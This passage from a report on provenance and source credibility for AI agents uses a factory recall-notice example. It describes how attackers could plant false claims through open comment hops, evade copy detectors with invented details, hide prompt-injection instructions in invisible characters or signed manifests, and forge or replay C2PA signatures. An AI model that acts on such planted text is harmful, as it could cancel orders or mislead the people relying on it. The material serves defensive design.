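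A long chain is still a good reason to look for the original. The courts that Locke described refused a copy of a copy rather than giving it partial weight, so anyone who wanted to rely on the record had to produce better proof. The purchasing agent can often get better proof with one request, by fetching the notice from the manufacturer's website before it cancels an order. Most of the arithmetic is then unnecessary.

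### Matching the rule to the question

The minimum rule over labels fits integrity best, because the factory needs to know whether anyone outside a trusted group could have written part of the text. One open hop is enough to make the answer yes, and more open hops don't change it. Software can enforce rules based on this yes-or-no answer. For example, the factory can forbid its agent to cancel orders based on text that strangers could have edited. If every hop is trusted but each carries some risk of a break-in, the factory should also estimate the accumulated exposure or limit the length of the chain.

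The factory needs credibility expressed as a probability so that it can compare costs. If batch 320 has a 35% chance of being under recall, it makes sense to stop using those valves for a day if a faulty valve would cost more than about three times as much as the delay. The noise model is the best basis for this probability because it starts from what the factory already believed and uses error rates that the factory can measure by comparing summaries with their originals. Preferably, dropped and invented items should have separate rates. The product is an acceptable shortcut for names and numbers in short chains. Jøsang's rule is useful when the factory knows little about a hop and wants the agent to report that it doesn't know.

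There is a serious case against dividing the work this way. Integrity affects credibility, because a text that strangers could have rewritten is less likely to be true, so a single model could cover both. If the chain has a 7.8% chance of being open to attack, an attacker always makes the answer false, and accuracy is otherwise 0.83, then overall accuracy is 0.765. This calculation uses everything the factory knows, whereas a label discards most of it. A label also puts nearly all web text at the lowest level, so it can't help the agent choose between a respected trade site and an anonymous blog if both allow comments. An agent that refused to act on anything with that label could hardly use the web.

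These are good reasons not to rely on labels alone, but the single model's 7.8% is a guess about people who will respond to whatever rule the factory adopts. If the factory acts on any text with an exposure below 8%, an attacker can look for chains that qualify. Someone who tries 100 hops, each with an independent 2% chance of being open, has an 87% chance of finding at least one. A low average risk therefore offers little protection against a persistent attacker, who can cancel a large order by getting a single false recall notice through.

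The agent should therefore keep the two judgments separate but use the label when estimating the probability. If the label shows that strangers could have edited the summary, the agent should estimate its credibility with error rates for hostile text, which are far higher than the ordinary ones. The agent should not raise the label because the claim looks credible. A believable batch number is no evidence that the manufacturer wrote it, because a competent attacker would also choose a believable one.

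## Grading intermediaries and counting independent sources

The reliabilities in the factory's calculations were guesses. To replace them, the factory would need a record of how accurately each website, scraper and model had passed on earlier claims. It would also need a rule for claims that arrive by more than one route, because three websites reporting the same recall may all have copied it from one article.

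Raja proposed a system for both in July 2026, based on the methods Muslim scholars developed for judging hadith, the statements attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. After his death in 632, these statements passed through ever longer chains of people, some of whom misremembered or invented them. Scholars therefore attached to each statement its isnād, the complete list of people who had transmitted it, and established rijāl, the study of how honest and precise each transmitter was. In Raja's version, the transmitters are sources, scrapers, language models and human contributors, and the statements are factual claims in a knowledge base that AI agents compile.

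### How a chain gets its grade

Each claim carries an ordered record of everything that created, changed or relayed it, with times and version numbers. A registry grades each of these transmitters as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, and adds an error rate only where someone has measured one. Transmitters are graded separately for each subject, because a model that is accurate on historical dates may be poor at quantum equations. Hadith scholars likewise could judge one person precise in law but unreliable in history. A new version of a model starts without a grade. Since a provider may change a model without changing its version name, Raja also advises regular retesting.

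Attaching a chain to each claim, rather than to the whole page, would help in the recall case. The chain for batches 310 to 340 would start with the manufacturer, and the chain for the extra batches would start with an unknown commenter. This works only if the scraper records which words came from the comment.

Raja also distinguishes a transmitter's precision (how rarely it introduces accidental errors) from its integrity (whether someone can make it pass on falsehoods). The aggregator has high precision and low integrity, since it copies articles accurately but lets strangers write on the page. But the registry stores one grade for both, so it has the same drawback as any combined trust score.

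A chain takes the lowest grade among its transmitters, following the same weakest-link rule. If a step is missing from the record, the chain's grade can be no higher than weak, even if every recorded transmitter is reliable. This gives developers a reason to keep complete records, but it has no effect when nobody notices the gap. The reference software also doesn't lower the grade for repeated steps, so two passes through the same error-prone scraper get the same grade as one.

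US evidence law has a similar rule for hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Justia's *Rule 805* (2012) reproduces the text of Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which the hearsay rule does not exclude a statement within a statement "if each part of the combined statements conforms with an exception". Crushendo's *FRE 805 Double Hearsay*, a study guide, gives the example of a hospital record in which a patient describes being hit by a truck. The record qualifies as a business record, and the patient's words qualify as a statement made for medical diagnosis. If either part did not qualify, the hearsay rule would exclude the patient's account. Rule 805 sets no limit on the number of links. Satisfying it means only that the hearsay rule doesn't exclude the statement, and the judge or jury must still decide whether to believe it.

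Raja modifies the weakest-link rule for some language-model steps. Steps such as extracting text or cutting it into pieces can only lose or corrupt information, so nothing later in the chain can raise the resulting grade. When a model writes new text from several sources, it may use its training to correct an earlier error, or replace a correct statement with a mistaken one it learned in training. Such a step can always lower a claim's grade, but Raja allows it to raise the grade only if independent evidence supports the correction, and only up to the model's own grade.

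These steps are hard to tell apart in practice. Raja counts lossy summarising among the steps that can't repair anything, but a summarising model has the same broad training as one that combines sources, and it can also add things, such as the false permissions that Chu found. Treating every summariser as lossy is safer, because a lossy step can never improve a grade.

### From a grade to a decision

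A good chain can carry a false claim, so the framework checks the content separately. A program compares each new claim with the existing knowledge base and classifies it as agreeing, contradicting, or undetermined. The chain's grade and the result of this check determine what happens to the claim.

| Chain | Content agrees | Content contradicts | Program can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, every transmitter reliable | Serve | Send to a person as a priority | Serve with a caveat |
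| Complete, but at least one transmitter is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat and look for confirmation | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| A weak transmitter or a missing step | Hold until an independent chain confirms it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| A rejected transmitter | Reject the claim and quarantine the transmitter | Same | Same |

Raja works through the claim that a photon's momentum is Planck's constant divided by its wavelength (p = h/λ). The claim comes from OpenStax's openly licensed textbook *University Physics*. A well-graded scraper extracts it, and a language model then analyses it and writes it up. The model has just changed version, so it has no grade for either step. The chain is complete but belongs in the second row of the table.

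The knowledge base already has a page that gives momentum as mass times velocity (p = mv), without limiting this to classical physics. A photon has no mass, so this formula conflicts with the one in the new claim, and the claim goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees that each formula is right in its own field and adds that qualification to both pages. Later readers don't have to resolve the conflict again, and the outcome counts towards the model's future grade.

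An earlier prototype found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks, and in every case both statements were true in their own fields. These results show that the content check can find real conflicts, but not that it can find errors.

### The test on 20,000 claims

To test the grading, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from two sets of physics textbooks and deliberately damaged some of them, for example by swapping digits, flipping signs or dropping the word "not". Two scrapers and two language-model steps then passed the claims along. The scrapers had fault rates of 1% and 18%, and the language-model steps had fault rates of 2% and 15%. The system used 30% of the claims to work out the grades and the other 14,001 to test them.

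The software quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter, and every decision could be traced to the grade that caused it. This mainly confirms that the software followed its rule. Based on the fault rates, roughly three-quarters of the quarantined claims were undamaged, so the rule discards a lot of good material.

The system also had to learn the grades from audits, and it did so for three of the four transmitters. It rated the 1% scraper reliable, the 2% model acceptable, and the 15% model rejected in 49 of 50 cases. The worst transmitter, a scraper with an 18% fault rate, never received a grade. Raja blames a lack of data and notes that grading each subject separately multiplies the data needed. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the setup, which assigned the scrapers to claims evenly at random and should have given the bad one about half the claims.

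Whatever the cause, the failure exposes a weakness in the table. The table ranks an ungraded transmitter alongside acceptable ones and above weak ones, so the worst scraper was treated better than it would have been with an accurate grade. As with Jøsang's base rates, an attacker could exploit this by setting up a new, ungraded service.

The system served only 4.8% of the claims, and none of those were damaged. Raja had planned to compare its error rate with a simpler filter's at equal coverage, but couldn't because the lowest coverage in the comparison was 20%. At that coverage, the simpler filter had an error rate of 15.1%, but its confidence scores were unrelated to the damage, so it was little better than choosing claims at random. The test also assumed a human reviewer who never made mistakes, which may account for some of the system's accuracy.

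The content check was the main reason for the low coverage. It compared words rather than meanings and was inconclusive for most textbook prose, so most claims in the second row went to review. In another run, a more lenient grading policy raised coverage from 7.1% to 10.0%, but the number of transmitters whose grades the system recovered fell from two to none.

The test therefore shows that developers can build such a system and trace its decisions, but not that grading transmitters works better than a simpler method. Because the damage was random, the test also doesn't show how the grades would hold up against an attacker who earns a good grade with accurate claims and then passes on a false one.

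### Several routes to the same claim

The weakest-link rule would discard many true claims that arrive through a poor chain. Raja therefore lets independent chains raise a claim's grade if at least one of them meets a minimum standard.

Agreement among sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. If three independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If two of them copied the third, all three are wrong 20% of the time. Suppose one valve batch in ten is faulty and each source misreports 20% of batches, whether faulty or sound. One report that batch 320 is under recall raises the probability that it is faulty from 10% to 31%. Three independent reports raise it to 88%, but three copies of one report leave it at 31%.

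Many sources fall somewhere in between. Three journalists who read the same recall notice may each notice something the others missed, but they all inherit any mistake in the notice. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calculates what such reports are worth when their errors follow a normal distribution and are all equally correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two reports' errors, m reports are worth

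m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8. No number of reports can be worth more than two.

An agent can't work out ρ from the reports alone. Bara proves this with two sources that are each right 70% of the time and both answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The probability that yes is correct is 70% if one source copied the other and 84.5% if they are independent. The agent sees the same two answers in both cases, so any rule based only on their content must be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them. Wording can suggest whether a source copied but can't prove it, because independent sources may use the same words and a copier can change them.

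Bara also measured the effect of ignoring shared origins. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, and a formula combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, all treated as independent, the range was far too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it contained the true revenue 93% of the time, so the shared memo caused the problem, not the number of estimates.

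Sources can also share errors because they use similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A second model may also be bad at catching these mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that they accepted a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined to give it. If the factory's agent runs on the same model as the summariser, its agreement with the summary is weak confirmation.

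Agents that read the same material can reach a false consensus even without copying one another. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared one information feed. Rumour acceptance stayed above 50% both when the agents took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

### Finding copies from shared mistakes

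Websites spread false reports by copying them long before language models did. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Websites rarely disclose what they have copied, so an agent may have to infer it.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes a way to detect copying between sources. Two sources that make the same mistake probably have a common origin, because there are many ways to be wrong. Shared true statements are weak evidence of copying, since accurate sources agree on the truth anyway. In the paper's example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 introduced another error.

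| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
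| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because source 3 in effect votes three times. To detect this, the method calculates the odds that two sources are dependent from the number of true values they share (t), the number of false values they share (f) and the number of times they differ (d):

odds = α/(1 − α) × (1 + cε/(1 − ε))^t × ((cn + ε − cε)/ε)^f × (1 − c)^d

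Here α is the initial probability of copying, ε is the error rate of an independent source, c is the share of a copier's values that it copies, and n is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. If α and ε are 20%, c is 80% and n is 10, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 40, and each difference divides them by 5.

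Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, so the probability that they are dependent is above 99.9%. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two, so the probability for them is 1.7%. If two sources agreed on five true values and no false ones, the probability would be 38%.

A copier might have checked some of its values independently, so the method reduces its vote rather than removing it. With c at 80%, a source that copies one other source gets a fifth of a vote. The false entries for DeWitt and Halevy then get 1.4 votes each and lose to the true ones, which get two. BEA still wins for Carey, because sources 1 and 2 disagree. The method corrects this by giving more weight to source 1, which is right more often.

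The calculation depends on which values are false, which is what the method is meant to find out. The method therefore starts with a provisional answer, uses it to look for copiers, recounts the votes and repeats. This can go wrong if most sources are wrong at the start. The method works best with many facts that each have many possible wrong answers. If there were only two wrong answers per question, a shared error would multiply the odds by 8 instead of 40. A single valve recall would give the factory little evidence, but a record of how the same trade sites had covered hundreds of earlier recalls might be enough.

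### Raja's tests of corroboration

Raja's software instead checks the chain records for dependence. It counts two chains as independent if they share no transmitter, model family or original source. Hadith scholars likewise checked whether several apparently separate chains had passed through the same person.

In one test, the software matched statements in English Wikipedia articles with statements in Simple English Wikipedia articles, and raised the grade of a deliberately weakened chain in all 603 cases. In eight further checks, it correctly left the grade unchanged, for example when the chains shared a model family or an original source. In another test, on physics textbooks by different authors and publishers, it raised the grade in all 104 cases, but Raja did not test cases where the grade should stay unchanged.

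These results show that the upgrade rule works as intended once the software has found a match and accepted the chains as independent. They are much weaker evidence that the software can recognise independence. Writers often produce Simple English articles by simplifying the ordinary ones, as Raja acknowledges, so some of the 603 upgrades probably rested on copies. The matching was also imperfect, since only 65% of the Wikipedia pairs in a sample Raja inspected were clearly the same fact.

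### Whether language models count copies as evidence

If nothing removes the copies, the model has to judge them itself. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models with false claims about invented people, so that the models could not check the claims against what they had learned. Each report came from an invented news outlet.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
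|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated copies almost as if they were separate confirmations, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note by rejecting every claim, including the true ones, even though it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about how many sources there were.

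Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting statements from a government body and a social media user. The models generally preferred the government's version, but switched when the user's statement appeared twice, even under the same username. They kept their original preference when a single copy of the statement carried two usernames, so repeating the text had more effect than adding a second source. Telling the models to ignore repetition was usually not enough, but training one small model further and prompting it about credibility cut the bias by up to 79%.

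Newer models do better when told how the reports are related. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) stated the origin of each report in the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 2 percentage points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second speaker relied on the same evidence, and by 59 when the second speaker had separate evidence. But a model can recognise a difference between sources without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet its choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two sources' records.

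Telling a good model to count each source once can make it worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources and told them how closely the errors within each source were linked. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as three if their errors were unrelated, as 1.7 and 1.3 at two intermediate levels, and as one if they were exact copies.

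When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 tests and moved away from the correct probability. The size of the change implies that their answers had been almost exactly right without it. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in this case, but improved its accuracy by about the same amount when the reports were copies. Developers should therefore test the instruction on their own model before adopting it. The larger models' good results depended on information about how the reports were related, which a web page seldom provides.

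### Removing copies before the model reads them

A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgment by showing it only one report from each group of copies. Copies are common. Metales and colleagues looked for near-identical text in 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Search tools don't remove these duplicates because they rank passages by relevance, not novelty. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that removing exact duplicates caused no measurable loss in answer quality.

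Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. When phi4 received every report, it accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. When it received only one report from each group, it accepted 9% of those spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

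Comparing text caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten, so the researchers added a second detector that checked how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report were new. This detector caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source as another article, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add details of their own. An attacker can also evade the detector by adding invented details, and phi4 then accepted 34% of the false claims.

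Using these detectors to count sources without also checking the claim would be a mistake. In a simulation, the researchers tested a rule that accepted any claim that seemed to come from two separate groups. If an attacker sends ten copies past a detector that catches 92% of them, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10) that at least one will look like a new source. The rule accepted 57% of the copied lies and rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

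Neither detector helps when two outlets agree on a lie and write their own stories about it, because there is no copying to find. phi4 accepted 60% of such lies with or without the filter. The Pravda network is easier to deal with because its sites republish the same material, but a more careful operation could give each site its own reporters and invented witnesses.

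## Signed provenance standards and what survives republication

Metales and colleagues had to compare wording, names and quotations to find copied reports, and their detectors missed many rewrites. Digital signatures would remove some of this guesswork. If the manufacturer signed its recall notice and every later party kept the signature with the text, the factory's agent could check who had signed it and whether anyone had changed the text since.

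The best-known standard for signed provenance is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Most people who use the standard sign images and video, but it now covers text too.

### How a signed record works

The names of the parts come from the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*. To sign the recall notice, the manufacturer's publishing software would do the following:

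1. Write assertions, which are statements about the notice, such as when the manufacturer created it and with what program.
2. Compute a hash of the notice's text and record it as a further assertion. This ties the record to one exact sequence of bytes.
3. Gather the assertions into a claim.
4. Sign the claim with the manufacturer's secret key.
5. Optionally, ask an independent time-stamping service to confirm that the signature existed at a certain time.
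6. Pack the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, and attach it to the notice.

The factory's software checks the record by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the one in the manifest. It then tests the signature with the manufacturer's public key, which the manufacturer supplies in a certificate. The certificate names the key's holder, and a company called a certificate authority vouches for it. C2PA (2025) keeps a trust list of the authorities it recognises, much as browser makers do for secure websites. If the certificate doesn't trace back to an authority on the list, the software should treat the signer as unknown.

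When someone edits a signed item, compatible software adds a new signed manifest that records the earlier item as an ingredient. The earlier manifest stays in the file, but the full text of the earlier version normally doesn't. The factory could check the manufacturer's signature on an ingredient's claim, but it would have to fetch the original notice to recompute the ingredient's hash.

### Attaching a manifest to text

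A plain text file contains only its characters, with no room for the hidden metadata that an image file can carry. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, from April 2026, offers three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts them into practice. Encypher helped write the text part of the standard and sells signing services based on it.

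| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | In a script element in the page's head, or at a separate address that a link element gives | Web pages |
| Structured text | In a comment or header block, between fixed opening and closing markers, either in full or as a link | Source code, XML, Markdown |
| Plain text | At the end of the text, as invisible characters | Text files and passages that people copy and paste |

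The second method works with any format that allows comments. *c2pa-structured-text*, a software package for this method, lists comment styles for Python, SQL, CSS, HTML and many other formats. Publishers can also keep manifests in a separate repository, which C2PA recommends considering for formats that can't contain one.

The third method uses variation selectors, which are invisible Unicode characters that normally choose between two forms of the character before them, such as a plain symbol and a coloured emoji. There are 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so the software can turn each byte of the manifest into one selector. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 characters to the recall notice and nearly 20,000 bytes to the file, because each selector takes up three or four bytes.

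Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, that the method uses valid characters in a way the Unicode Standard forbids. They accept that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or displaying text. Their objection matters in practice because a program that follows the Unicode rules has no reason to preserve thousands of selectors that don't select anything.

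A document can carry only one manifest under each method. Encypher's library reports an error if it finds two, so if an aggregator pasted two signed notices into one text file, the file would fail the check even if the aggregator had copied both perfectly.

The latest version, 2.5, came out on October 9, 2026. RSS and Atom feeds can now carry manifests, as can WARC, the format web archives use to store pages. Signed feeds would help with an early hop in the recall chain, but a signature on a whole feed would stop matching once a feed reader separated one item from the rest. A signature on an archive file would show that the archive had not changed the file since signing it, but not whether the page was honest when the archive collected it.

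### Filters that remove invisible characters

Developers often strip invisible characters from text before a model reads it, because attackers can hide instructions in them. These characters include variation selectors, so a thorough filter deletes the manifest along with any hidden instructions. Even a narrower filter could stop a validator from recognising the manifest, because the invisible block begins with a character that many programs delete as a stray file marker.

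There seems to be no published test of how often this happens. Encypher says the characters survive copying and pasting, but gives no figures for common editors, websites or filters. Filtering leaves the visible notice unchanged, so it looks like one that was never signed, and the factory cannot tell whether a careful scraper or an attacker removed the signature.

The factory can avoid the problem at its own hop if its software checks the manifest and stores the result separately before removing the invisible characters and passing the text to the model. Encypher's library suits this because it returns the manifest and the clean text as separate items. But if the aggregator or the scraper has already removed the invisible characters, the factory has no manifest to check.

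A filter that deletes invisible characters should also delete well-formed manifests, because their assertions can contain ordinary sentences, and an attacker could put instructions in one. The model should receive the outcome of the check, such as the signer's name, instead of the manifest.

The other two methods don't depend on invisible characters, but they put the manifest in a page's head or comments, which text extractors usually discard. The extractor in Saxton's test, for example, would have dropped a manifest in a source-code comment.

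### The recall notice from signing to summary

Suppose the manufacturer signs its notice and everyone in the chain is honest and willing to use the standard.

| Step | Does the manufacturer's hash still match? | What an honest party could sign |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer publishes the notice | Yes | The notice |
| A mirror site copies the whole file | Yes | Nothing new, or an extra manifest that records the republication |
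| The trade site places the notice in an article | No, unless a reader can cut the exact original back out | The article, with the notice as an ingredient |
| The aggregator shows the article above readers' comments | No | The article and each comment as separate items |
| The scraper extracts the text | No, and the manifest is usually gone | The extracted text, with the page as an ingredient |
| The model writes a summary | No | The summary, with the extracted text as an ingredient |

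The match usually fails at the first republisher. If the manufacturer used the HTML method, its hash covers the whole page, including menus and footers. The trade site puts the notice into its own page design, so the hash fails even if every word is the same. The plain-text method works better because the manifest can be copied along with the words. But the trade site has to copy everything from the first character to the last invisible one, and a validator has to know where the signed text begins. Adding a headline before the text or straightening a quotation mark breaks the match.

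Excerpts fail for the same reason, since a single hash can't confirm part of a text. A publisher could avoid this by hashing each paragraph separately, hashing the results together in pairs until one value is left, and signing that value. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the notice had eight paragraphs, anyone quoting one would need to send only three extra hashes for a reader to recompute the signed value. Encypher's library instead binds its text manifests to one hash of the whole text.

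Signing is most difficult for the aggregator. If it signs the whole page as one item, its signature also covers the stranger's false batch numbers. To be accurate, it has to sign the article and the comment separately and say that an anonymous user wrote the comment. The scraper then has to preserve that separation in its output, which takes more work than adding a signature at the end.

At the last hop, the company that runs the summarising model can sign the summary and list the text it received. The factory then knows who produced the summary and from what, but not whether the batch numbers still match the original notice, because the new signature covers whatever the model wrote. The manufacturer's signature covers only the original notice. A dishonest aggregator could list the genuine notice as an ingredient of a text with invented batch numbers, and a poorly designed validator might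 then show the manufacturer's name beside words the manufacturer never wrote.

The factory can still use the ingredient record to identify which notice to fetch. The agent's software could then retrieve the notice from the manufacturer, check it against the old hash, and compare its batch numbers with those in the summary, which is a much stronger check than counting valid signatures along the chain.

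All of this requires every intermediary to take part. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of doing so, the factory would get a complete record for about one notice in sixteen. When one intermediary omits the record, the next can honestly sign only that it received certain text from a certain address.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a claim about particular bytes, and that those bytes have not changed since. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the signature certifies that nobody has modified the metadata since signing, but not that its assertions are true. A guiding principle of C2PA's *Content Credentials* is that the specification should only establish whether provenance data validates, not rate it as good or bad. The World Privacy Forum, a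 research group, also observes that the system isn't built to check facts.

A signature does not protect against a signer who omits a faulty batch or inserts a prompt injection. Whether a verified signature should change how the agent labels the text is a separate decision.

Two other mistakes are easier to avoid: assuming that a valid signature is the manufacturer's, and assuming that a signed notice is current. A validator that displays "valid" may mean only that somebody with a recognised certificate signed the text. An attacker with a certificate in another company's name could sign a false recall, so the factory's software must compare the signer with the manufacturer, ideally using a certificate it already holds from earlier dealings. An old notice also keeps its valid signature after the manufacturer has replaced it, so an attacker could circulate a version that omits batches added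 later.

A missing signature is harder to interpret. The blogger Goedecke notes that most signed images are AI-generated and few photographs are signed, so anyone can make an AI image look ordinary by removing its signature. Similarly, suppose forged recall notices never carry the manufacturer's signature. If only 1% of genuine notices arrive signed, a missing signature is 1.01 times as likely with a forgery as with a genuine notice, which is almost no evidence. If 99% arrive signed, a missing signature is 100 times as likely with a forgery.

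The weight of a missing signature as evidence depends on the share of notices that are still signed when they reach the factory, not the share that manufacturers sign. If the manufacturer signs everything but honest republishers lose the signature 90% of the time, a forged notice is only about 1.1 times as likely as a genuine one to arrive unsigned. An agent that rejected every unsigned copy would therefore reject mostly genuine notices.

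### How often platforms remove provenance data

The best evidence that republication removes provenance data comes from social media. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight major platforms. According to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description. One video isn't enough to estimate a precise rate, but the same result on eight platforms suggests that removal was routine.

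Other tests have measured whether platforms label AI-generated uploads. They used different files and platforms, so the rising percentages are only weak evidence that labeling has improved.

| Test | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | AI images and videos on the same five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
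| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% |

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran its second test because the platforms had promised to label AI-generated content. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, asking ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one kind, so this produced 17 files, 15 of which carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers posted each file to every platform that accepted it and checked for a label after 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. With so few files and a single attempt at each, the differences between platforms could easily change in another test.

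A platform can read a file's provenance manifest, show viewers a label and then send out a copy without the manifest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own label to the downloads, and some YouTube downloads contained Content Credentials, but the other platforms mostly added nothing. An agent that received a file without a manifest from Instagram or X would have no record to check, even if human visitors had seen a label.

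The signals that survived were those Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Google's tool looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which would explain why the watermark outlasted the attached metadata.

Software can also recover a lost manifest by reading an identifier from a watermark, or computing a fingerprint that tolerates small changes, and looking up the manifest in a registry. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) assigns high confidence if the attached manifest fails but the ones found through the watermark and the fingerprint both match the file, in which case someone has probably replaced the attached manifest. It assigns low confidence if only the fingerprint leads to a match.

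A video can lose its credentials without passing through a platform. The Decoder found that OpenAI's Sora videos kept their credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking. A scraper that saved videos the second way would lose the credentials even if its operator didn't intend to hide the videos' origin.

None of these tests used text. Nobody seems to have signed a set of articles, passed them through syndication, feeds and extraction programs, and counted the surviving manifests. The rates for images are a poor substitute, because platforms mainly lose image metadata by re-encoding files, whereas text loses it through page redesigns, extraction and filters. The loss could well be greater for text, since web articles rarely keep their form when republished, while images often do.

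### Forged credentials and weak checks

A manifest that survives may still be false. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, and a flaw was discovered within days. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used one of these cameras to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the camera's certificate in November, so validators should have stopped trusting it. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved validator reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

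The researchers trace the missing revocation check to a decision in the C2PA specification. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because asking a certificate authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. It also forbade the alternative, a downloadable list of revoked certificates, which the researchers consider better for privacy. They regard the missing check as the most damaging flaw because it lets an attacker with a stolen key sign anything.

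Golaszewski and colleagues formally analysed the specification's protocols, tested real validators, and found several other problems. The time-stamping service signs the manufacturer's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker could replace the timestamp to make an old recall notice look recent. Certificates also expire. An unchanged image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later. Valves may stay in use for decades, so a factory that relied on signed notices would need to store its own record of each successful check.

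C2PA's conformance programme doesn't remove these doubts, because it certifies products largely on their makers' own statements and nobody examines the source code. The researchers conclude that people shouldn't yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems fair for the general-purpose validators they tested, but a factory that wrote its own validator could require stricter checks.

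*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) showed that a compromised Android phone can sign any image as an unedited photograph. The secret keys never leave the phone's security chip, but whoever controls the phone can tell the chip what to sign. YouTube displayed one of the forgeries as "captured with a camera". Google accepted that the weakness was real but declined to fix it, saying that it would have to redesign the operating system. Signed text is vulnerable in the same way, because someone who broke into the manufacturer's publishing system could use it to sign a false recall with the genuine key, however well the manufacturer protected that key.

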